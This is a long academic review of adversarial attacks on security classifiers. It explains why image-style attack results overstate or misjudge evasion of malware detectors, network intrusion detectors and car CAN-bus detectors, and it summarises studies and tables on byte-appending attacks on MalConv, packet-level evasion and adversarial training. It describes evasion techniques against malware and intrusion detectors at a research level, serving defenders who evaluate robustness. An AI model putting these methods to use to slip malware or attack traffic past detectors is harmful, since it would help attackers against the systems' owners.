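| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic cleaning does not undo the change | Usually not considered | The change survives tools that strip out redundant code |

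In an image attack, the norm limit preserves both semantics and plausibility, but a malware researcher has to ensure each separately. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the formal definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass. In the Android experiment, the team also installed and started each altered app in an emulator, which they call only a smoke test. According to Ling and colleagues, the claim that an attack preserves the program's function rests on limited checking for most attacks on Windows detectors.

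Preprocessing matters because other software usually handles a file before the detector does. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack for adding only manifest entries, which a simple check for unused permissions could remove. An experiment that sends altered features straight to the classifier omits this defence.

Meeting these constraints can also change features the attacker didn't plan to change. To add a system call to an app, for example, an attacker has to supply the call with valid inputs, and the code that does this may add other features. Pierazzi and colleagues write these unplanned changes as η, which is zero for photographs. A malware detector receives x + δ* + η instead of x + δ*.

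An attack that succeeds in feature space can fail in a working app, because the code that adds one feature may bring in others. Suppose a linear detector adds up the weights of the features present and flags any app that scores above zero. A malicious app scores +1.0. In feature space, the attacker adds two features, with weights of −0.8 and −0.6, and the score falls to −0.4, so the attack succeeds. But in a working app, the code behind the first feature also needs a permission with a weight of +0.5 and contains a web address with a weight of +0.1. The real score is +0.2, and the detector still flags the app.

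Side effects can also help the attacker, since their direction doesn't depend on the gradient. The same code may produce different side effects in different programs, which makes them hard to predict. A feature-space success rate could therefore be well above the rate for working programs, and no fixed correction converts one to the other.

### What a change costs

Norms are a poor measure of how hard a program is to alter. Demetrio and colleagues replace them with a more general version of the attack:

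$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(h(x; \delta), y; \theta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\delta) \le \varepsilon$$

The function h applies the change, δ contains its parameters, and g assigns it a penalty. If the change rotates an image, δ is the angle. The usual image attack is the special case in which h adds δ to the pixels and g is a norm.

They measure changes to Windows programs by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of bytes someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one file into the other. Unlike an ordinary norm, edit distance can compare files of different lengths. It also counts an insertion as a small change even when it shifts everything after it. Adding X to the start of ABCD changes the letter at every position, but the edit distance is 1.

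Edit distance is useful for comparing how much of a file different attacks rewrite, but it does not measure whether the program still works. Changing the single byte that turns "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" may break a program, while adding 10,000 bytes that Windows never loads does no harm. Attacks therefore need a separate pass-or-fail test of whether the program works. Among programs that pass, the attacker is probably limited more by computing time, the number of queries to the detector, and the risk that the result looks unusual than by edit distance.

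A large change to a program can go unnoticed because users see only what the program does when it runs, whereas they see all of a small photograph at once. An analyst might open the file and compare it with other programs, but usually doesn't have the original.

The Android experiment shows that counting features can be misleading. Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They attacked the linear DREBIN detector and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between Android detectors.

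Every altered app evaded the detector it targeted, excluding those on which the program-analysis software failed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. Evading Sec-SVM took more features than evading the ordinary detector, over 50 on average. But the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded the ordinary detector on general measures such as size, and the vast majority stayed within the range of nearly all harmless apps.

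Sec-SVM was therefore a clear improvement by the usual feature-space measure, but it made little difference to an attacker who could copy in whole pieces of code. Researchers who allowed at most 30 added features, as Demontis and colleagues did on DREBIN, could easily have rated it as robust. Even before any attack, Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%) of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 (90%) for the ordinary detector.

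### A detector trained on 12.5 million files

Even experiments on real programs can give misleading results if the detector was trained on too few of them. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) reported that changing less than 1% of a file's bytes cut the accuracy of MalConv, the detector that reads whole files, by more than 50%. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) tested whether similar attacks also worked on a detector trained with as much data as a security company might use.

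"Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection" compares three MalConv models trained on different datasets. The first was trained on a "Mini" set of 8,598 files, about the size of the dataset in the earlier work. The second was a public model trained on the 900,000 files in EMBER's training set, and the third was trained on a "Full" set of 12.5 million files. On the Full test set, the Mini model had an accuracy of 73% and the Full model 89%.

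For each model, they picked 400 malicious files that the model detected and added bytes to the end of each file, which doesn't affect what the program does. The table shows the percentage of files that then evaded detection.

| Added bytes | Number added | Mini | EMBER | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied from harmless files | 500 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied from harmless files | 10,000 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
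| Chosen with one gradient step | 500 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Chosen with one gradient step | 2,000 | 2 | 18 | 30 |
| Chosen with one gradient step | 10,000 | 1 | 33 | 71 |

Suciu and colleagues could not reproduce two earlier results from *Adversarial Malware Binaries*. The paper reported success rates of up to 15% for random bytes, but they got 0% on all three models. They also rebuilt its main attack, which adjusts the added bytes over many gradient steps, and none of the resulting files evaded detection.

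Testing on the small dataset overstated the danger of one attack and understated that of another. Copying bytes from harmless files worked better against the Mini model than against the Full model, while the single-step attack looked useless against Mini but evaded Full 71% of the time. Suciu and colleagues think the Mini model had overfitted, giving too much weight to particular byte sequences from its few harmless files. They also suggest that a model trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, which makes a single gradient more informative to an attacker. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them separately.

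One step of the white-box attack on MalConv succeeded 71% of the time and many steps never did, whereas on images extra steps nearly always strengthen such an attack. The failure probably comes from how the attack handles bytes, so it doesn't show that MalConv resists attacks with many steps. MalConv converts each byte into eight numbers before processing it, and the attack adjusts those numbers and then picks the closest real byte. In a photograph, the equivalent rounding moves a colour by half a level at most, but the closest byte may be some way from where the gradient pointed. Suciu and colleagues saw some bytes cycle through the same few values without settling. Their version also marked the empty space after a file differently from the original, which might have contributed.

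The single-step attack succeeds largely because of a weakness in MalConv's design. The network divides a file into 500-byte blocks, and each of its 128 filters keeps only its strongest response across the whole file. At most 128 blocks can therefore affect the classification, and added bytes can displace the blocks that identified the file as malware.

The number of changed bytes was again a poor measure of an attack. Suciu and colleagues instead altered unused gaps inside the files, and changing about 1,000 bytes there fooled the Full model 27% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for the same number of bytes at the end. But files had only about 2,000 bytes in these gaps on average, so this attack could not reach a 71% success rate.

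These rates also apply only to files under 990,000 bytes, because the test excluded larger ones. In a separate random sample of 200 malicious files, 13% were too long for MalConv to read in full, so it would never read bytes added at the end. All three models had ordinary training, so the rates don't apply to a detector trained to resist altered programs.

Executables differ most sharply from images in how often adversarial examples transfer between models. On images, single-step examples often transfer even between different architectures. Suciu and colleagues made single-step examples on the EMBER model and tried them on the Full model, then did the reverse. At most 2 of 400 evaded the second model, although the two models had essentially the same architecture and differed mainly in their training data. Counting only the files that evaded the first model, as Yu and colleagues do with images,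 would raise the rate, but probably only to a few per cent. An attack with more steps or a better way of choosing bytes might transfer more often, but Suciu and colleagues left that for later work.

### Malware drawn as pictures

Converting programs into greyscale images seems to bring the two fields together, since researchers can then use image networks without modification. Malimg, the oldest of the common datasets, contains a little over 9,000 malware images from 25 families, which are groups of malicious programs with shared code or a common origin. *MalNet* (Freitas, Duggal and Chau, 2021) introduced a much larger collection of 1,262,024 images made from the compiled code of Android apps.

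Image networks find useful patterns in these pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on MalNet detected 84% of malicious apps while flagging 10% of harmless ones, and larger networks did no better. The false positive rate is a problem because few people would keep a detector that flagged one harmless app in ten.

A more recent study looks at families only. Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, trained networks to place pictures from the same family close together. They then tested how often a picture's nearest neighbour came from the right family:

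| Training pictures | Test pictures | Right family |
|---|---|---|
| Malimg | Malimg | 94.0% |
| A subset of MalNet | Malimg | 88.5% |
| Both | 17 families from a third source | 73.1% |

The 73.1% on the 17 new families is far above the roughly 6% that guessing would give. The 88.5% is harder to interpret. Deshagouni and colleagues describe both datasets as Windows malware and suggest that the network learned structures common to all Windows programs, but the MalNet pictures come from Android apps. The test also compared each Malimg picture with the labelled Malimg pictures in the rest of the test set. Pictures of programs from the same family can look very alike, so even an untrained network might do fairly well, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. Every test picture was malware, so none of these figures measures detection.

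Changing pixels in a picture of a program can break the program. Ling and colleagues describe ATMPA, an attack that applies FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack directly to pictures of malware. It fools the classifier but destroys the program's structure, so the result can't run. Later attacks had to be much more restricted in what they change. COPYCAT leaves the original picture unchanged and appends the adversarial one to it, while AMAO makes the file resemble the adversarial picture by inserting instructions that do nothing, only where the program allows it. A success rate for unrestricted pixel changes on Malimg is therefore a feature-space result, just as it would be for binary features.

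Shrinking the pictures widens the gap further. Deshagouni and colleagues resize everything to 224 by 224 pixels, so in a picture of a 2-megabyte program each pixel blends roughly 40 bytes. An attacker who knows which pixel to lighten still doesn't know which bytes to change. Turning "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" would change what the program does but shift the pixel by only about a fortieth of one grey level. Rounding would probably erase that shift, and the classifier would then receive the same picture as before.

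Tests borrowed from image research can also lose their meaning when applied to executables. Deshagouni and colleagues tested their Malimg model by adding noise to the images, blanking out rectangles, cropping them and rotating them by up to 10 degrees. The share of correct matches stayed above 84%. Rotation is a reasonable test for photographs, which may be tilted, but a malware author can't rotate a program, and random noise in its bytes would stop it from running. Deshagouni and colleagues plan to test altered programs that still work, which would be far more informative.

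Malware authors also commonly use packing, which changes the whole image but keeps the program intact. Packing compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small piece of code that restores it when it runs. Freitas and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that image methods withstand packing and encryption, while Deshagouni and colleagues say that both destroy the patterns these methods rely on. Neither group reports separate results for packed files. The second view is more plausible, because good encryption makes any program look like random noise, and encrypting the same program with two different keys gives two unrelated images. Image methods might still appear to work if all the samples in a family used the same packer, but the network could then be recognising the packer. That would cause false alarms, because makers of legitimate software use packers too.

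## Where the conclusions fail for network traffic

An attacker who alters a program controls the whole file, but network traffic is an exchange, so part of what an intrusion detector receives comes from the machine under attack. Most detectors also receive statistics about many packets instead of the packets themselves, and an attacker can rarely change one statistic without changing others. Attacks designed for photographs tend to ignore these constraints, which don't apply to photographs.

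### From packets to the classifier

Suppose an attacker is guessing passwords on a company's login server. The attacker's computer and the server exchange packets, and monitoring software reduces the exchange to a row of flow statistics. CICFlowMeter, a common program for this step, produces statistics about lengths, counts, times and speeds. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds such statistics from each packet's header length, payload length, time since the previous packet, and flags, which are one-bit markers with uses such as opening or closing a connection.

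Many of the statistics describe traffic in only one direction. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses separate features for forward packets, which come from the computer that opened the connection, and backward packets, which carry the replies. In the password attack, the attacker chooses the size and timing of the forward packets, but the server determines those of the backward packets. The attacker can influence the replies, perhaps by requesting a larger page, but can't choose their average length. The flow's duration and bytes per second depend on both sides. An attacker controls both ends only in special cases, such as when malware on an infected computer contacts the attacker's own server.

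As with programs, an altered row is a possible attack only if some real exchange of packets would produce it.

### What real traffic has to obey

Several kinds of constraint limit which rows are possible:

- Protocol rules tie features together. TCP, which carries most web traffic, uses flags to manage a connection. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no such flags, so a UDP flow with a TCP flag can't exist.
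- Categories have no values in between. Software often encodes the protocol as three numbers, for TCP, UDP and ICMP, of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. A gradient attack can easily produce a flow that is 0.97 TCP and 0.03 UDP.
- Counts and sizes are whole numbers, often with a minimum. A TCP header takes 20 to 60 bytes and grows in steps of four.
- Gaps between packets can't be negative, and some attacks depend on their timing. A slow denial-of-service attack ties up a server by holding connections open with very little traffic, so sending much faster may defeat its purpose.
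- Software computes many features from other features. An average is a total divided by a count, and a speed is a total divided by a duration.

Computed features cause problems even when the change is tiny. For example, 10 connections of 500 bytes each, spread over 20 seconds, total 5,000 bytes. An attack in feature space raises the total by 3%, to 5,150 bytes, without changing the other features. The table compares the result with three ways of actually sending 150 more bytes in the same time.

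| | Connections | Total bytes | Average | Largest | Standard deviation | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Attack raises only the total | 10 | 5,150 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| 15 more bytes in every connection | 10 | 5,150 | 515 | 515 | 0 | 257.5 |
| 150 more bytes in one connection | 10 | 5,150 | 515 | 650 | 45 | 257.5 |
| An eleventh connection of 150 bytes | 11 | 5,150 | 468 | 500 | 101 | 257.5 |

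The attack produces a total of 5,150 bytes across 10 connections averaging 500 bytes. Such traffic cannot exist, because 10 connections at that average carry 5,000 bytes, and carrying 5,150 would take 10.3 connections. The three changes an attacker could make to real traffic also change other features, raising the average in two cases and lowering it in the third. Any of these side effects might cancel the benefit of the higher total.

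Universal attacks, which apply one fixed change to many inputs, are especially likely to break the arithmetic that links features such as totals and averages. Adding 150 to the total and 15 to the average keeps the two consistent for 10 connections but not for 20. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) reports that no earlier universal attack on intrusion detectors accounted for the exact relationships between features.

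### Learning the rules from data

Writing every rule by hand requires a lot of expertise. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, whose group later ranked 576 white-box attacks, had software learn the rules from examples instead. They used NSL-KDD, a set of connection records dating back to 1999, and a set of phishing and legitimate web pages.

Their algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that any real record breaks. Suppose SSH (remote login) appears in the records only over TCP, NTP (clock setting) only over UDP, and DNS (address lookup) over both. The algorithm keeps the rules against SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, and deletes any rule against DNS over either protocol. For continuous features such as packet rates, it sorts the values into ranges and then learns rules about the ranges.

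The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers cut the network features from 41 to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They also kept the most permissive version of the rules to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. This still left 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for web pages. Some matched what an expert would write, such as the rule that a rejected connection carries no data.

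They then attacked both classifiers with PGD. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke the rules, and on both datasets at least 60% did after more than 10 attack steps. Next, they used a solver to try to repair the invalid examples by altering up to a fifth of their features. Enforcing the rules this way raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%, with the largest gain on the phishing data. On network traffic, long PGD runs produced more examples that the solver couldn't repair, which also raised the measured accuracy.

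Part of this gain comes from the scoring. Sheatsley and colleagues count every example that the solver fails to repair as correctly classified, which is fair because nobody could send such traffic. But the result then depends heavily on how poorly PGD is suited to the rules. The solver failed on about 40% of the PGD examples for web pages.

They also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples violated the constraints, and the solver produced valid versions nearly every time. The constraints therefore protected the models against PGD, but would probably protect them much less against an attacker who accounts for them.

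Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, got similar results with seven attacks from image research. They altered only the malicious records in NSL-KDD, and up to 80.3% of the resulting examples were invalid. Discarding the invalid examples reduced the harm done by most of the attacks by 52% to nearly 100%. The most practical attack was JSMA, which changes a few features at a time. They judged FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method less suitable because these tend to change every feature. However, discarding invalid examples doesn't show how well an attack designed to produce only valid ones would do.

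Both teams may also have accepted traffic that can't exist. The filter that Grini and colleagues describe checks protocols, services, flags and yes-or-no values, but not sums, so it would pass the row with 5,150 bytes. Rules about ranges of values, like those in the 2021 study, would probably pass it too. But some learned rules were too strict, since 1.7% of the real test records in NSL-KDD broke them. The 82% and 80.3% are best read as evidence that invalid examples are very common, rather than as precise rates.

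### Assumptions in published attacks

In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) reviewed 17 earlier studies of attacks on network intrusion detectors. They rated the real-world feasibility of three as high, five as medium and nine as low. They credited only six of the 17 with respecting the relationships between features.

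Seven of the studies assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. According to the review, this is very unlikely in practice, because even companies that buy these products often don't know how they work inside. The other ten claimed a black-box setting, but four of them relied on access that a black-box attacker wouldn't have. None of the ten adequately explained how the attacker would gather information about the target.

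These ratings are judgments, and probably generous in places. Ennaji and colleagues credit all three highly rated studies with respecting feature relationships, yet they complain that two of the studies don't clearly explain how they did so, and that the third doesn't examine how its timing changes affect other statistics. They also had a reason to stress the faults of earlier attacks, since they were introducing their own. Still, the typical attack study in this field seems to assume independent features and full access to the detector.

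### Building the attack from packets

An attack can keep a flow's statistics consistent with one another by altering packets and recomputing the statistics from them. PLAA, the method of You and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program goes through a malicious flow one packet at a time and may lengthen the packet, change the gap before it or add flags. Its reward rises when the detector becomes more likely to label the flow harmless, and falls when the flow's speed moves away from that of the original attack.

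They tested it on five kinds of malicious traffic from three datasets, against six types of detector. On average, 92.78% of the flows that a detector had originally caught evaded it after the changes. They also scored realism by how far each altered flow differed from the original attack, where zero means no difference. The table gives averages over the six detectors, with realism scores as percentages.

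| Type of attack | Evasion rate | Change in length | Change in gaps | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | 91.0% | 28% | 7% | 46% |
| Network scanning | 92.1% | 56% | 60% | 32% |
| Password guessing | 93.5% | 46% | 24% | 55% |
| "Generic" attacks | 93.3% | 41% | 42% | 29% |
| Random inputs (fuzzing) | 94.0% | 18% | 14% | 19% |

These are large changes compared with anything in the image experiments, and they matter for the slow attacks, which depend on being slow. Lengthening packets makes a flow faster, and the speed of these attacks changed by 46% on average. The attacks might still work at the new speed, but the realism score can't be used to check this because it measures only distance from the original. Nobody sent the altered traffic to a server, and You and colleagues say their evaluation relies heavily on datasets.

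There are two further reasons to doubt that a real attacker would reach 92.78%. Their method doesn't separate the attacker's packets from the replies, so it may include changes that the attacker couldn't make. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, yet the program trains for over 4,000 rounds on the detector's own flow statistics and output probabilities. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the arithmetic of flow statistics is much of a defence on its own.

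### Which type of detector is hardest to fool

Raj and colleagues compared three types of detector, two neural networks and a random forest, on about 246,000 test flows from a dataset of traffic between internet-connected devices. They attacked the neural networks directly. A random forest has no gradient, so they attacked it with adversarial examples generated against the network they call a CNN. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

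| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1 | 95.5 | 49.5 | 85.4 | 28.7 |
| LSTM | 99.4 | 85.0 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| Random forest | 99.98 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 28.0 |

The random forest had the best accuracy on clean traffic and by far the worst under the smallest attack. The researchers attribute this drop to the fixed thresholds in its decision trees, since a tiny change to an input value can push it across a threshold. They recommend CNNs for real deployments.

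The experiment doesn't support that recommendation. The model they call a CNN has six fully connected layers and, as they describe it, no convolutions. Their attacks changed all 30 features and ignored the constraints, which they concede would produce broken packets. They also attacked harmless flows, so a false alarm counted as a successful attack.

The random forest may have collapsed partly because its features included each flow's timestamp, which is an unusual choice. If each attack in the dataset ran at a set time, a forest could reach nearly perfect accuracy by learning the schedule. Every feature was scaled by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.01 means 1% of a standard deviation. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, the perturbation would shift a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly enough to put it outside the period when its attack ran. Retraining the forest without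 timestamps would test this explanation.

PLAA produced nearly the opposite ranking. Of its six detectors, the random forest was the hardest to evade, with an average evasion rate of 90.1%, and a network combining convolutional and LSTM layers was the easiest, at 95.8%. The gap is small and the datasets differ, but the reversal is consistent with what Demontis and colleagues found on digits and Android apps. In their tests, random forests were weak mainly against attacks that shift nearly every feature, which real traffic rarely allows.

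### When evading the detector defeats the attack

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) checked whether altered attacks on cars still did what the attacker wanted. A car's control units exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. An attacker who takes over one device on the bus can send false sensor readings or commands.

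Researchers tested six detectors that learn the pattern of normal messages and flag those that differ too much from it. They adapted attacks from image research to the network. The attacker could alter only the false messages, not the legitimate ones around them, and had to round every value to a whole number that the message could hold. The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the detection rate, averaged over two datasets of real traffic, one of them with synthetic attacks.

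| What the attacker has | Basic iterative method, shrinking steps | Basic iterative method, L2 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | 7.8 | 20.1 | 30.9 |
| Only its training data | 0.8 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Only data from a similar car | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Knowing the detector helped the attacker far more than having its training data did, and having that data was hardly better than having data from a similar car. Longari and colleagues also say that altering an attack sometimes made it easier to detect. But in one set of results, detection rose by 12 to 17 points on four detectors even though the average alteration rounded to zero. At least some of these increases may therefore come from a mismatch with the baseline.

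They then plotted the altered messages next to the original attack and the normal signal. In some cases, the attack evaded detection and kept roughly its intended shape. In others, the messages evaded detection but were almost identical to what the legitimate unit would have sent, so the result was nearly the same as making no attack. This was particularly common when the attack moved a single signal gradually towards a false value, because the gradient pushed the signal back towards normal.

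A detection rate counts an undetected attack as a successful evasion even if the attack no longer has its effect, so the drops in the table overstate the danger. It is unclear by how much, because the comparison relies on example plots and doesn't count how many attacks kept their effect. The researchers also had no test vehicle, so they couldn't observe how a car would respond.

Timing was also an obstacle, because these attacks need repeated calculations and messages on the bus follow each other too quickly for that. The team prepared evasive messages in advance for 12 message types. For two types, the prepared messages would still evade detection at many later moments. For the other ten, they would do so reliably only if the preceding traffic was almost the same as in the original recording. An image attacker can take as long as necessary, because the photograph doesn't change in the meantime.

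### What carries over from images

Fairly small changes to network traffic can fool an intrusion detector, just as small changes to images can fool an image classifier. In the car experiments, the L2 attack changed the most altered value in each message by an average of 8% of its range, and cut detection by 20 points when the attacker had the detector.

Perturbation budgets do not carry over. If software scales each packet property to run from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 has very different effects, as the ranges given by You and colleagues show:

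| Property | Full range | Change allowed by 8/255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header length | 20 to 60 bytes | 1.25 bytes | No change possible, since the smallest step is 4 bytes |
| Payload length | 0 to 65,535 bytes | 2,056 bytes | More than a standard Ethernet packet can carry |
| Gap between packets | 0 to 120 seconds | 3.8 seconds | Many times a typical gap, which is under a second |

Sheatsley and colleagues argue for the L0 norm instead, because it avoids comparing bytes with seconds and focuses on which features an attacker can change. It is a better fit, but it can still rule out changes that any sender can make. Putting 150 more bytes into one of the 10 connections is a single action, yet it changes five of the six statistics in the table, so a limit of three features would exclude it. A limit on changes to the traffic itself, such as extra bytes or added delay, would better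 reflect the actual burden on the attacker.

Attacks that change every feature, such as FGSM and PGD, poorly model a network attacker, who can't set the server's replies and can't change a total without changing the corresponding average. Their success rates don't apply to network traffic either. If 82% of an attack's examples describe impossible traffic, at most 18% can be real successes, even if all the examples fool the classifier. The real rate could be lower still, because some of the remaining 18% may no longer do what the attacker wanted.

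## Testing whether an image-style defence protects a security classifier

Defenders can train a detector on traffic that no attacker could send, such as the invalid examples PGD produces. If doing so taught the detector to resist valid examples too, security companies could use the best-tested defence from image research without first building a realistic attack. In published experiments, this training worked fully for one group of traffic detectors, partly for some PDF detectors and hardly at all for two Windows malware detectors.

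### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on the training data D. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker picks the change from the allowed set S that maximises the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

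Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with PGD. For each small batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, they run seven PGD steps against the current model and then update the model once on the altered pictures. This requires eight gradient calculations where ordinary training requires one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

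Adversarial training is meant to protect a classifier only against a chosen set of changes, and image researchers normally test with the same set. For malware, the set should contain the changes that leave a program working, but projected gradient descent (PGD) cannot search that set.

### How far the defence has come on CIFAR-10

Even on images, where S is easy to search, adversarial training leaves many errors. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.71% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, which is an easier test.

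AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. MeanSparse, the second-ranked entry on RobustBench, adds an operation to the top model. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that works around operations that interfere with gradients. RobustBench therefore lists the best-known robust accuracy separately, and that figure is safer to quote.

Typical models do much worse. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024, averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, even the most robust model scored 44.78% under AutoAttack.

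Recent gains depend heavily on synthetic pictures. The top CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million of them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests up to 50 million, and reports further gains from using the image generator's internal representations during training. Training on synthetic data would be harder with malware, because a synthetic program has to run, not just resemble a real one.

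More data and computing probably won't bring robust accuracy to 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that it will level off near 90%, about the same as people's accuracy on the attacked pictures. In a small human study, roughly 10% of those pictures no longer fitted their original labels. So the usual assumption that a picture within 8/255 of a cat picture still shows a cat seems to fail fairly often under a strong attack.

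### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects a model against realistic attacks. They trained one version of each model normally, one with unrealistic examples and one with the same number of realistic examples. They then tested all three versions against a realistic attack.

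They did this for text classification, botnet detection and Windows malware detection. A botnet is a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. The cost of making one adversarial example varied enormously:

| Case | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.70 | 4.7 |
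| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these speeds, PGD would take three seconds to produce the 1,500 malware examples used for training, and AIMED would take almost 19 hours. AIMED is slow because it edits real program files, runs each one in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to check that it still works, and repeats the process with the most promising versions. FENCE works on traffic statistics, changing one feature and then adjusting every related feature to keep the record consistent.

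The table below shows robust accuracy in per cent. The last column measures how much of the benefit of realistic training the cheap examples provided:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{A_{\text{cheap}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{realistic}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Each A is the accuracy under the realistic attack after the training named in its subscript.

| Data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples | Share of gain |
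|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 | 3% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 | 24% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 | 12% |

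On botnet traffic, PGD training worked as well as FENCE training, although every PGD example violated the constraints on real traffic. PGD training also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less. This performance is usually measured by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious record higher than a random harmless one. On Virut, the AUC was 79.96% without hardening, 78.75% after PGD training and 71.91% after FENCE training.

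The 100% figures need some caution because they count only altered botnet records. A detector that flagged everything would also score 100%, and Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report false positive rates. The Rbot detector was poor even before hardening, with an AUC of 63.52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

On Windows malware, PGD training raised robust accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the roughly 1,069 test files. The margin of error is about ±2.6 points, so there may have been no improvement. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 didn't help either.

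MoEvA2's failure is more surprising because all of its examples satisfied the written constraints on malware features, such as the rule that a program can't import more named functions than its total number of imports. Robust accuracy after training on them was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening. Satisfying the constraints was therefore not enough to make the examples useful. They were also slow to generate, at 36 seconds each.

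For text, the unrealistic attack misspells important words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while TextFooler replaces them with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of the successful misspelled examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Training on misspellings gave partial protection against TextFooler. It did better against PWWS, another synonym attack, providing 36% to 56% of the gain from realistic training. Training on misspellings still protected less than realistic training when extended from five passes through the data to 20.

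### Direction, size and features

To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the low-compute attacks and the realistic attacks made to the same inputs. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, as Demontis and colleagues did for gradients, so 1 means the same direction. They measured size by dividing the distance an attack moved an input by the input's distance from the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class.

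| Data | Cheap attack | Cosine similarity to realistic attack | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

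On the botnet detector, PGD and FENCE shifted the features in almost the same direction, and both relied most on changing the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD also changed every other feature it could, but only slightly. A detector that learned to resist PGD therefore had to stop relying on the feature that FENCE needed to change.

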